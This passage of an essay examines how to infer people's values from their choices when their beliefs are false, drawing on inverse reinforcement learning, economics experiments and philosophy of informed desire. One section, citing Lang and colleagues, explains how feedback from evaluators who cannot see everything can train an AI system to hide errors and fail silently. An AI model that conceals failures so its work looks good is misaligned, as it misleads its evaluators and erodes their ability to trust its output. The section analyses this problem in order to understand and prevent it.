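The researchers also showed the same choices to human volunteers, who attributed them to systematic errors much as the models did. The agreement is encouraging, but a model can infer only the kinds of error that the researchers listed in advance, and that list was their normative assumption.

### Watching the same goal in two places

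If we don't know the goal, we can try observing someone pursuing it in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this reveals the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward, if the environments are different enough. In our example with 10 states and 4 actions, ten numbers are undetermined in each environment. But the same 40 rewards have to fit both environments, so we have 40 equations for 20 unknowns.

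Observing someone in two environments isn't always enough. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the method fails if we can adjust the rewards in each environment, without affecting behaviour in either, so that they become the same in both. For example, we learn nothing new from a second grid that differs from the first only in colour. The method doesn't require observing the same person twice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as watching two experts who share a reward function.

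Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the agent chooses optimally given them, apart from some randomness. The person who thinks the grid wraps around violates this assumption. She will hold the same false belief in a second grid, and an observer who uses the real layout will misinterpret her actions in both. The 40 equations will then usually have no solution, so the observer can at least tell that one of his assumptions is false. If he knew what she believed about each grid, he could use her beliefs in place of the real layout and the method would work again.

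### Separating what she values from what she expects

Marklund and Van Roy have a solution for the person watching the clips. They score a clip by adding up the rewards during it and then adding how good she thinks the future looks from where it ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

They call this the "bootstrapped return", and we used it to calculate the totals in the table. The machine estimates r and V separately and doesn't assume that V is accurate. It therefore gives the left edge a high V, because she expects the robot to reach the treasure quickly from there, but r still rewards only the treasure.

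Her choices can separate the two. Suppose we show her two three-step clips that both end at the left edge. In one, the robot waits at the edge the whole time. In the other, it waits in the next cell and moves to the edge on the last step. Whatever she believes about the edge, V is the same for both clips. If she valued the edge for its own sake, she would prefer the first clip, where the robot spends longer there. In fact she has no preference, so she must value the edge only for where she thinks it leads.

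Marklund and Van Roy prove a theorem that covers more general cases. It has two conditions:

- Some reward function captures her preferences among complete futures, including gambles between them.
- She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She imagines these futures using one fixed picture of how the robot will behave and how the world works, which may be wrong.

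If both conditions hold, some r and V will reproduce all her choices between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks complete futures as she does. The proof also requires her to think that where a clip ends doesn't affect how the robot spends its time in the long run. So the theorem as stated doesn't cover someone who thinks one wrong turn could trap the robot for good.

They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side, so she placed a high value on every corner. The two made different choices, but the method found the same reward function for both. The method needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, and fewer when the two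 clips being compared ended in the same place.

These people were programmed to choose according to the theory. Real people might instead judge each move against the best move they think they can make. Marklund and Van Roy show that if someone with false beliefs does this, their own method, too, will infer that she values the left edge. The method also assumes that she picks the clip she prefers more often than not. If she reliably picked the other one, the method would infer the opposite of what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies.

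All of these methods need a model of how people choose, and no model is exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a 2024 follow-up paper, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward function goes wrong. They found that even a very mild departure can cause a very large error. A slightly wrong model can do well in a particular case, but a model that predicts someone's behaviour well may still have her values wrong.

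### Evaluators who are wrong about what an AI system did

The person watching the robot could see what happened in each clip and was wrong only about what would happen next. People who judge AI systems' work can also be wrong about what a system has already done. This matters because developers train these systems partly by asking people which of two responses is better and rewarding the kind they prefer.

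Leon Lang and colleagues analysed the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). As Marklund and Van Roy summarise it, evaluators often can't see everything a system did, so training may encourage behaviour that looks good to them but isn't.

Suppose an evaluator asks an AI system to write a program. She values a program that works at 1, one that fails with a clear error message at 0, and one that fails silently at −1, because she might rely on it. She runs the program, sees no error message and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it works. So she rates it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, well above a program that fails with a clear error message. But the program has failed silently. If the developers assume that she knew this, they will conclude that she likes silent failures and train the system to hide its errors.

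The developers could avoid this mistake by taking her beliefs into account. If they know that her credence was 0.9, they can tell that her rating combines the values she gives to a working program and to a silent failure. They can't work out both values from one rating, since she would also have given 0.8 if she valued each outcome at 0.8. But if she gives 0 to another program that she is only 50 per cent sure works, the only values that fit both ratings are 1 for a working program and −1 for a silent failure. More ratings wouldn't help if she were equally confident every time. Lang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in general. Even when we know what evaluators can and can't see, we can sometimes work out their values from their feedback, but sometimes those values remain ambiguous.

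In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré propose interpreting evaluators' feedback by modelling what they believe about a system's behaviour. Those beliefs are difficult to get right. Suppose our evaluator was only 70 per cent sure that the first program worked, and so rated it 0.4, but the developers still think she was 90 per cent sure. They will calculate that a working program is worth 0.5 to her and a silent failure −0.5. Both numbers are wrong, but the developers will still see that she prefers an error message to a silent failure. Had they assumed that she knew what the program did, they would have concluded the opposite.

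## What people choose once their beliefs are corrected

The developers in the last example misjudged how sure the evaluator was that the program worked, but they could have asked her. Economists who study people's choices can likewise ask people what they believe, tell them the facts and see whether they choose differently, or look at what well-informed people choose. Each method replaces an assumption about beliefs with some evidence, but requires another assumption.

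### Asking people what they expect

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should ask people what they believe as well as observe what they choose, and he uses the ultimatum game to show why. One player, the proposer, offers a second player part of a sum of money. If the second player accepts, they divide the money that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters have concluded from this that proposers care about fairness.

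Manski imagines a selfish proposer, who wants as much money as possible, and a fair one, who cares equally about both players' payoffs. Either could have any of three beliefs about how the other player will respond. If they are dividing $100, they will make these offers:

| Believed chance that the other player accepts $0, $25 or $50 | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
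| 50%, 75%, 100% | $25 | $50 |
| 0%, 33%, 100% | $50 | $50 |
| 0%, 25%, 50% | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. The selfish proposer in the bottom row expects to make $25 on average by offering $50 (0.5 × $50), but only $24 by offering $40 or $60.

We can tell some proposers apart by asking what they expect. Someone who thinks a $25 offer has a 75 per cent chance of success would expect to make an average of $56.25 from it. If she offers $50 anyway, she gives up an average of $6.25, presumably to be fair. But asking doesn't help with the middle row, because both proposers there have the same belief and make the same offer. We would need to see another choice, such as how much they give when the other player can't refuse.

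This approach also relies on people reporting their credences accurately. Manski describes a 1994 survey of American workers in which men put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15 per cent on average. In the next year's survey, 15 per cent of men had none. They were much less accurate about burglary, putting the chance at 16 per cent on average when only 5 per cent of men reported one the following year. In another survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before they turned 20 at about 20 per cent on average, when the historical rate was 0.4 per cent.

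The teenagers may not have been so gloomy. Some people say "50 per cent" when they mean they have no idea, and a few such answers can raise an average a lot. Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that someone with no idea can say "0 to 100". Experimenters can also pay people by a formula that gives them the highest expected payment if they report their credences honestly. But such a payment is a bet on what happens, so it could mislead us about Mr Smith's credences, because he needs money more if his wife dies.

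Manski says that even with accurate reports, economists have to make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary from person to person. To predict what people would do after hearing news, we also need to know how the news would change their beliefs.

### What employees believed about their health plans

Handel and Kolstad added people's reported beliefs to a model of their choices in *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (2013 working paper, published in 2015). They studied a large American firm whose employees chose between two health plans that covered the same doctors and treatments. The comprehensive plan paid nearly all of a family's bills. Under the high-deductible plan, a family paid the first $3,750 and then a tenth of the rest, up to a total of $6,250, but the firm put $3,750 into a savings account for them. Compared with the comprehensive plan, the high-deductible plan therefore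 left a family $3,750 better off if they needed no care, and at most $2,500 worse off if their bills were very large.

In 2011, 11 per cent of employees chose the high-deductible plan. Handel and Kolstad calculate that 60 per cent would have ended the year better off with it if they had made about half of the extra tax-free payments the savings account allowed, and 35 per cent if they had paid in nothing extra. An economist who saw only the choices would conclude that most employees strongly disliked risk.

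Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to 4,500 randomly selected employees, and 1,661 replied. About 20 per cent wrongly thought the comprehensive plan gave them access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30 per cent weren't sure. On average, employees who got this wrong gave up $2,267 more to have the comprehensive plan than those who got it right.

To show how much this matters, Handel and Kolstad describe a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing some smaller amount. Someone who didn't mind risk at all would accept a possible loss of up to $1,000. Their estimate for the average employee depends on what the model takes into account:

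| What the model takes into account | Largest loss the average employee would accept |
|---|---|
| Health risks and attitudes to risk | $367 |
| The above, plus a tendency to stay with the same plan | $812 |
| The above, plus misinformation and expected hassle | $913 |

So the employees minded risk much less than their choices suggested. But false beliefs explain only part of the change, and the largest step came from accounting for people's tendency to keep their existing plan. The last step also includes the time employees expected to spend on paperwork under the high-deductible plan. This mixes false beliefs with values, since an employee may overestimate the paperwork or may estimate it correctly and hate doing it.

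The employees answered the survey after choosing their plans. Some may have known little about the alternative because they had already picked the comprehensive plan for other reasons. Handel and Kolstad ran several checks for this, but they didn't control who knew what. They also warn that the results are specific to this firm, where about half the employees earned at least $125,000 a year. Elsewhere the correction could go the other way. If employees wrongly thought the high-deductible plan had the better doctors, some people who hated risk would choose it, and we would think they minded risk less than they do.

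### Telling people the facts

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to inform. For *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), the economist Robert Jensen arranged interviews in 2001 with 2,250 boys at schools in the towns and cities of the Dominican Republic. The boys were in the last year of compulsory schooling, and most students there left school after that year. Interviewers asked them what they would earn between the ages of 30 and 40 if they left now, and what they would earn if they finished secondary school. They also asked what other men of that age earned. Jensen compared the answers with earnings from a household survey.

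| Average monthly earnings, in pesos | Boys' estimate for themselves | Boys' estimate for other men | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school only | 3,516 | 3,478 | 3,180 |
| Secondary school | 3,845 | 3,765 | 4,479 |
| Difference | 329 | 287 | 1,299 |

The boys expected secondary school to add about a quarter as much to their earnings as the survey suggested. They seem to have been wrong about wages in general, because they made the same mistake about other men. If they had only expected less for themselves, they might have had a good reason, such as going to bad schools or expecting employers to discriminate against them.

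The mistake was large enough to change which option looked better. If future earnings are discounted by 5 per cent a year, the boys' figures imply that leaving early gives lifetime earnings worth 11 per cent more than finishing secondary school, even if school is free. On the survey's figures, finishing is worth over 15 per cent more than leaving, after subtracting the costs of schooling. An observer who assumed the boys knew the real figures might have concluded that they hated school or cared little about the future.

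Jensen randomly selected half the schools, and the interviewers there told the boys what the survey had found. Four to six months later, these boys expected to gain much more from secondary school than the others did. Over four years, they completed 0.20 more years of school on average than the others. Without the information, some of them would therefore have left school earlier because of a false belief.

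The correction had a limited effect, though. Among boys who received no information, those who expected secondary school to add 1,000 pesos more than others did were about nine percentage points more likely to finish it. If the belief caused that difference, correcting the whole error would lead only about nine more boys in every hundred to finish, while about seventy dropped out.

The poorest boys did not stay in school any longer, although their beliefs changed as much as those of the least poor boys, who stayed an extra 0.33 years. Jensen's explanation is that poor families couldn't pay for more schooling even when they wanted it. If so, we can't conclude that the poorest boys valued leaving school for its own sake. To find out, we would have to offer them the money as well as the facts.

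### Reminders and corrections

Information can change a choice without correcting a false belief. A shopper may know that an efficient light bulb uses less electricity but not think about her electricity bill when she compares prices. If a sign shows the cost of running each bulb and she then buys the efficient one, the sign may only have reminded her of something she already knew.

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used two randomised experiments to study ignorance and inattention among American light bulb buyers. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, gives the sample as 2,620 survey participants in its summary, *The Lightbulb Paradox*. Allcott and Taubinsky measured how information changed the same person's choices, so they didn't have to rely only on comparing group averages.

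Suppose a woman would pay $1 extra to have an incandescent bulb instead of an efficient one. After reading about running costs, she would pay $2 extra for the efficient bulb. The information has changed the relative value she puts on the bulbs by $3. The $3 measures how far she was from an informed choice, but it doesn't separate the effect of a false belief from the effect of inattention. We could learn more by asking her to estimate the running costs before she reads about them. Even then, she may guess what the researchers are hoping for, because she has to choose again right after reading about electricity bills.

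We could look for the same effect among Jensen's boys. About 12 per cent of them expected to gain more from secondary school than the survey suggested. If the information worked by correcting beliefs, it should have made these boys less keen to stay in school. If it made them keener, it probably worked by getting them to think about their future earnings.

Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone don't justify a ban on incandescent ones. Presumably some people would still want incandescent bulbs after learning what they cost to run. They may prefer the light or wrongly think efficient bulbs burn out sooner.

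### When a preference survives the correction

Political opinions often survive a correction too. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues ran online experiments with about 4,000 Americans, plus another 6,000 in follow-ups, and gave a randomly chosen group information about inequality and taxes. The information greatly changed people's views about inequality, but it only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they supported.

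The exception was the estate tax, the US tax on what people leave when they die. Only a small share of estates are large enough to owe it. When Kuziemko and colleagues told people this, support for the tax doubled. Many opponents had apparently been very misinformed about who paid it, so their opposition was based on an error.

People's other views on tax may depend on further beliefs as well as on what they value for its own sake. Someone who learns how unequal incomes are and still opposes higher taxes on the rich may think that people have a right to keep what they earn. Or she may want less inequality but believe that the government would waste the money. Kuziemko and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they prompted people to think badly of the government, support for programmes that transfer money to the poor fell substantially.

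That prompt may have worked by directing people's attention rather than changing their beliefs. Still, its effect suggests that many people's support for these programmes depends on what they think of the government. Facts about inequality can't correct a mistaken belief about government waste. We would have to ask someone with that belief what she would want if the government spent the money well, just as we asked the voter in the prison example to set aside the supposed benefits one by one.

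Some people may also not have connected their concern about inequality with the taxes that could reduce it, even if they had no false beliefs about either. The participants only answered questions, so we can't tell from their answers how they would vote or what they would pay.

A researcher can also miss a false belief because a related one is accurate. The people Berry and Coffman (2012) surveyed had fairly accurate beliefs about how much schooling raises wages for those in work, but they greatly underestimated the chance of having a job at all, especially for highly educated people. A researcher who told them about wages and saw them still choose to leave school early might conclude that they disliked school, when in fact they were worried about unemployment.

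Finally, people may not believe what a researcher tells them, in which case their unchanged choices are weak evidence about their values. Jensen checked for this by asking the boys again, months later, what they expected to earn. That is better than asking straight away, when people may repeat a figure they don't believe, much as some students went along with the claim that Julie and Mark had done no harm.

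### Watching people who already know

We can look at people who already know the facts, so that we don't have to persuade anyone. In 2013, an American pharmacy chain charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people who pay the extra $4.30 are making a mistake. It uses records from about 125,000 households that scanned their shopping between 2004 and 2011, many of which were also surveyed about their jobs and what they knew.

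The average household chose a national brand for 26 per cent of its headache remedies, while pharmacists did so for only 9 per cent. A shopper might buy Bayer, which costs $4.30 more than the store's aspirin, because she thinks it is worth $6 more to her, when its real advantages are worth only $1 to her. If she knew what a pharmacist knows, she would buy the store brand and be $3.30 better off, saving $4.30 and losing $1 worth of benefits.

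We can't observe the $1 directly. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand's real benefits are the same for informed and uninformed people, so that pharmacists' choices show what everyone else would choose if they knew as much. But pharmacists might have unusual tastes or different incomes, so the researchers took account of income and compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and at the same time of year.

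They also found that other well-informed shoppers behaved like pharmacists. People who could name the active ingredient in all five major brands were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than people who could name none. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were just as safe, those with medical jobs chose much as everyone else did. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, so their choice of store-brand medicine wasn't simply due to thrift.

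Chefs bought store brands for 77 per cent of basic foods, compared with 60 per cent for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average. Where even experts pay more for a brand, it is harder to say that other buyers are making a mistake.

In a report from the radio station WJCT (2013), a journalist asked people why they had bought brand-name painkillers. One woman said that Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. She might still want Bayer after a pharmacist told her everything there is to know about aspirin, and she wouldn't be wrong about anything. A man said he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap. He may be wrong about what his wife would think, but a pharmacist can't correct that belief.

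A lawyer said he would rather pay a couple of dollars more for aspirin than spend time working out which one to buy. He would probably buy the store brand if someone he trusted told him it was the same as the name brand. But he doesn't have a false belief about aspirin. He knows he doesn't know whether the two differ, and has decided that finding out isn't worth the trouble. If we counted everyone who would switch after learning the facts, we would overestimate how many people were mistaken.

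Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to use them, so their choices reflect more than accurate beliefs. With painkillers, people's expectations can also affect how well a drug works. If Bayer relieves a man's headache better because he believes it is stronger, correcting his belief could take away a real benefit, so what he would choose if informed may not be what suits him now.

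The political scientist Larry Bartels used a similar comparison in 1996 to study how information affects voting. The assumption that informed people have the same values as everyone else is harder to defend for voting than for aspirin. Nearly everyone who buys aspirin wants the headache to stop, but people who agree about what prison achieves can still disagree about what burglars deserve. Suppose we ask criminologists how long burglars should spend in prison, to estimate what our voter would think if she knew as much about deterrence as they do. If they recommend shorter sentences than she does, they may know something she doesn't, but people who think burglars deserve harsh punishment may also be less likely to become criminologists.

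## Judging a mistaken preference by what the informed person would want

Many philosophers would ask what the voter herself would want if she had the facts, rather than what criminologists want. They think that what is good for her, or what she has reason to do, depends on the answer.

The petrol drinker comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man is about to add tonic to petrol that he believes is gin, and Williams asks whether he has a reason to drink it. Drinking it would be rational given what he believes, but it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. It is more natural to say that he only thinks he has one.

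Williams prefers the natural answer. On his account, a person's reasons depend on his existing motivations, which include loyalties, emotional habits and projects as well as desires. But a desire gives him no reason to do something if he has it only because of a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man wants to drink *what is in this bottle* only because he falsely believes it is gin. He also wants gin, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy that desire.

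Williams corrects the man's beliefs but still starts from what the man cares about. In a Henry James story that Williams discusses, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family is very probably wrong if Owen has no relevant false beliefs and no reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. He would say the same of someone who needs medicine but truly has no interest in being healthy, though he thinks we are seldom sure that someone lacks that interest.

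### How much should we correct?

The American philosopher Richard Brandt went further in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person has to bring the facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, because hearing them once may change nothing. A man who still won't eat tomatoes after learning that they aren't poisonous has no false belief left to correct. But Brandt would call his disgust irrational if thinking often enough about the fact that tomatoes are harmless would cure it.

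Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who receives a job offer from Los Angeles. The thought of leaving Harvard appals the professor, but cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that feeling. He would then prefer the new job, although he may never have had a false belief about either job. His decision might also depend on how he pictured the facts. A photograph of a sunny beach may sway him more than a table of monthly temperatures, even if he learns the same thing about the weather from both.

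In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, the economist John Harsanyi separated a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her "true" ones. The true ones are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. He was asking which preferences a society should try to satisfy. According to *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025), he would also have excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

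In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) treats the informed person as an adviser. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to take A's place.

In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear liquids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows all this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear liquids. He would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place.

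On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would recommend, but the recommendation doesn't make the liquids good for him. In Railton's comparison, a perfectly informed physicist might give a sample of uranium a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, but she would do so because the laws of physics set that chance. We can also find evidence of what is good for Lonnie without consulting an imaginary adviser. Railton describes a second traveller, Tad, who has the same illness but wants clear liquids. Tad drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless.

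### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal people should give an extremely powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in this sense their "volition". A friend could help by telling Fred to ask for box B, letting him look inside both boxes, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Handing him the empty box because he asked for it would not help him.

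We need to correct only one belief to find out what Fred wants, but Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity requires an AI to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed.

Yudkowsky saw that this could lead a long way from what people want now. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her as she is today. The distance is small for Fred, who will agree as soon as someone opens box B. A wish he would form only after centuries of thought might horrify him now. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which a person's wishes could develop in several ways. The diamond example is a good reason to correct simple factual mistakes, but someone could accept Yudkowsky's account of Fred and still doubt that the wishes people would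 have after centuries of growth should guide anyone today.

### Comparing whole lives

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare drinks. But if Lonnie were deciding whether to become a priest or have children, Lonnie-Plus would need to know what each life would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that includes how things would look to us in every life we might lead. She doubts that anyone could have it.

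David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers two ways to inform the adviser. We could describe every life to him, but he might not learn from a description what it is like to raise a child or lose a religious faith, so he might have to experience each life himself.

Suppose the adviser lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all. One might be the life of an Amish farmer who knows little about what the rest of society offers. If the adviser has already been a film star, he can't find out what the farmer's life is like for someone who has never known anything else. We could make him forget each life before the next one starts and give him all the memories back at the end. But the farmer may think the film star's life is shallow, and the film star may think the farmer's is dull. The adviser can't tell which opinion is right just by remembering both,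 and his answer may depend on which memories come back first.

Character causes a similar problem. Someone shy enough to know what a shy person's life is like may be unable to appreciate an adventurous one. Rosati argues that no one could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life open to them.

Railton had answered part of this objection in advance. We are often fairly sure how one new fact would change what someone wants. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. Full information is many such facts, so we could try adding them one at a time until we reach Lonnie-Plus. This works only if the order makes no difference. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and Sobel's examples suggest the order can matter a lot. Railton also allows that the adviser may find several lives equally good. That would deal with a tie between farming and acting,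 but not with an adviser who can't compare them at all.

Fumagalli relies on "informed" preferences, which a person can form from accurate information about her options and careful judgement. He distinguishes these from "ideal" preferences, which she would have with complete information and unlimited ability to reason. Informed preferences also have to be reasonably consistent, and how much she needs to know may depend on who she is and what she is choosing. Fumagalli agrees that the theory of ideal preferences is untenable, but he thinks the objections from Sobel, Rosati and Loeb don't directly affect his own theory.

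This is a good answer for Lonnie, who needs to know about milk and dehydration but not what it is like to be a priest. It helps less when someone is choosing a career, because what each life would be like is among the most relevant facts, and she can know only part of this. She may still be able to rule out some options. Fumagalli mentions that when the amount people will pay for something varies with how we ask the question, economists can often set a minimum and a maximum. Similarly, a young woman might learn enough to know that nursing would suit her better than banking, without being able to rank nursing against teaching.

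### Information that changes what we like

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who enjoys eating with friends but would lose his appetite if he vividly pictured what was happening in their digestive systems. The picture would be accurate, and imagining it repeatedly might make him want to eat alone for the rest of his life. But he was never wrong about digestion, and it would be strange to say that his dinners with friends had been bad for him.

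If someone would stop wanting a thing once he knew more, that doesn't necessarily mean he was mistaken. Unlike Hume, who was wrong about what the fruit would give him, Gibbard's diner was right to expect a pleasant evening.

Cases that depend on imagination are harder to classify. Williams thinks that someone who imagines a plan more concretely may lose the desire for it and realise he had less reason to pursue it than he thought. Suppose a man longs to live on a remote island until he pictures its winters. He may always have known they were dark but never considered what three months of darkness would be like. This looks more like Hume's fruit than Gibbard's dinner, since he would have had to live through the winters.

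Railton's theory handles the dinner fairly well. An adviser who finds digestion disgusting would also know that the diner doesn't think about it, so he could recommend the dinner. The theory also deals with the objection that an informed person might want things that are useless to the actual one. A wine expert may want a rare bottle that would be wasted on a beginner, but she could advise the beginner to buy something cheaper. In Railton's example, A+ already knows everything and has no use for more knowledge, but he might well want A to go on learning. Sobel criticises the theory but accepts that asking for advice avoids treating the two people's interests as the same.

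Sobel also points out that we might not like the advice. Some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Someone who knew everything and reasoned perfectly might see ordinary human life in much the same way, and want his ordinary self to die. Loeb (1995) thinks a fully informed person would be so different from the actual one that it is hard to see why even the informed person's wishes *for the actual person* should matter to that person's good. We could require the adviser to want what is best for her, but then we would already need to know what that is.

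A person may also reject the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains that one of Rosati's arguments starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If learning everything about human history would turn a gentle woman into a cynic, she could reasonably ask why a cynic should decide what is good for her.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are among her motivations. The adviser would therefore start from the woman's wish to be gentle. That helps if she would still have the wish after learning more. But if learning about history would make her lose it, we have to decide whether she would have corrected a mistake or merely changed.

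### Deciding what counts as informed

Philosophers disagree about how to improve a person before asking what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals. Michael Smith requires her to have full information, or at least no relevant false beliefs. Korsgaard requires her to be practically rational, and McDowell requires her to be ideally virtuous. To ask what an ideally virtuous person would want, we need to know already what virtue is, so we can't use her answer to discover it.

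Even the milder proposals may depend on values. Harsanyi asked what people would prefer in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Suppose a widow would sell her house while grieving but keep it when calm. We might trust the calm decision more, but someone else might think that grief has shown her how little the house matters without her husband. Learning more facts about the house wouldn't be enough to settle this disagreement. Fumagalli quotes the economists McQuillin and Sugden, who call the ideas of complete information and unlimited reasoning "inescapably normative".

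The economist Douglas Bernheim tries to identify mistakes with fewer assumptions about values. As Fumagalli explains, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person sees her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen a different option if she had seen them correctly. When people choose differently in different settings without making such a mistake, Bernheim leaves open which choice is better for them.

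Bernheim's definition covers a man who pours from a bottle marked "petrol" because he misread the label. But if someone has filled a gin bottle with petrol, the man sees his options just as the available information suggests, so his choice may not count as a mistake, even though drinking the petrol harms him just as much. We could widen the definition to include facts he had no way of knowing, but then we would have to decide which of those facts matter.

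Some philosophers conclude that informed preferences are only a guide to what is good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. If Griffin is right, informing people helps because they get better at recognising what is good, not because wanting something makes it good. Fumagalli discusses a similar proposal from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them when they judge well and are trying to benefit themselves. Fumagalli objects that we can't tell how reliable this evidence is without some idea of what is good for people. Hausman answers that we know enough to begin with, such as that health and happiness are usually good for people.

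*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) argues that Railton's theory either gives people no reason to care what their fully informed selves would want or is circular. If we say only that Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, would want clear liquids, Lonnie can ask why he should care. If we add that Lonnie-Plus wants whatever is good for Lonnie, we are using what is good for Lonnie to explain what is good for Lonnie.

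Railton would answer Lonnie that people already care about what they would want if they were fully informed. Someone who wonders whether a thing he wants is really good for him usually worries that he doesn't know enough about it or hasn't thought about it clearly. He would worry less if he found out that he would still want it with all the facts. Railton admits that reason and logic may not require this reaction.

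Railton also accepts that, to flourish, some people may need things the rest of us find repulsive. He would call a cruel desire immoral while allowing that satisfying it could be good for the person who has it. Harsanyi excluded such desires because he was asking which preferences should count for society, rather than what is good for an individual.

### Why a false belief counts against a desire

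Hume's followers generally agree with him that we can't criticise what a person ultimately wants. But most of them also ignore desires that depend on false beliefs. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, asks how they can do both.

If Lonnie wants milk only to settle his stomach, we can easily explain what is wrong with his desire. Milk won't settle his stomach, so the desire gets in the way of something else he wants. Explaining what is wrong with a misinformed desire for something as an end in itself is harder. Jian describes an objection from Parfit and David Enoch, who ask why a desire is any better for taking account of the fact that a liquid is poisonous, unless that fact is already a reason to avoid the liquid. If it is, the Humeans are wrong, because some reasons don't depend on desires.

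Sobel replies that even if there is no fact about which ice cream flavour you should like, you still have to taste the flavours to find out which one you *do* like. Suppose a child says she loves pistachio because she has confused it with mint. She has told us how she feels about mint, so we correct her to learn how she feels about pistachio. We can do this without believing that pistachio has any value apart from her liking it. Railton has defended a similar view.

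The forum post *Against utilitarianism* expresses uncertainty about whether a related objection from Enoch matters for coherent extrapolated volition. It may matter less there because Yudkowsky wanted a goal that would lead to good results, and people's informed wishes could serve that purpose even if they were only evidence of what is good.

Jian thinks Sobel's reply explains mistakes about what people will like, but not all mistakes about what they want to achieve. A student might commit herself to becoming a lawyer and then not enjoy the work. She was wrong about what she would like, but she did want to be a lawyer. Jian thinks such a commitment can give a person some reason to carry on even if she won't enjoy it.

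Jian's other example is the European explorers who searched for El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America. They knew what they were looking for and would presumably have been delighted to find it, so their desire was genuine, but the kingdom didn't exist. Jian argues that a desire is a state that aims to bring something about, and that a false belief can make this impossible. The man whose glass holds petrol can't drink *the gin in this glass*, because there is none. If he just wants some gin, and another glass of it is within reach, his mistake needn't stop him from getting it.

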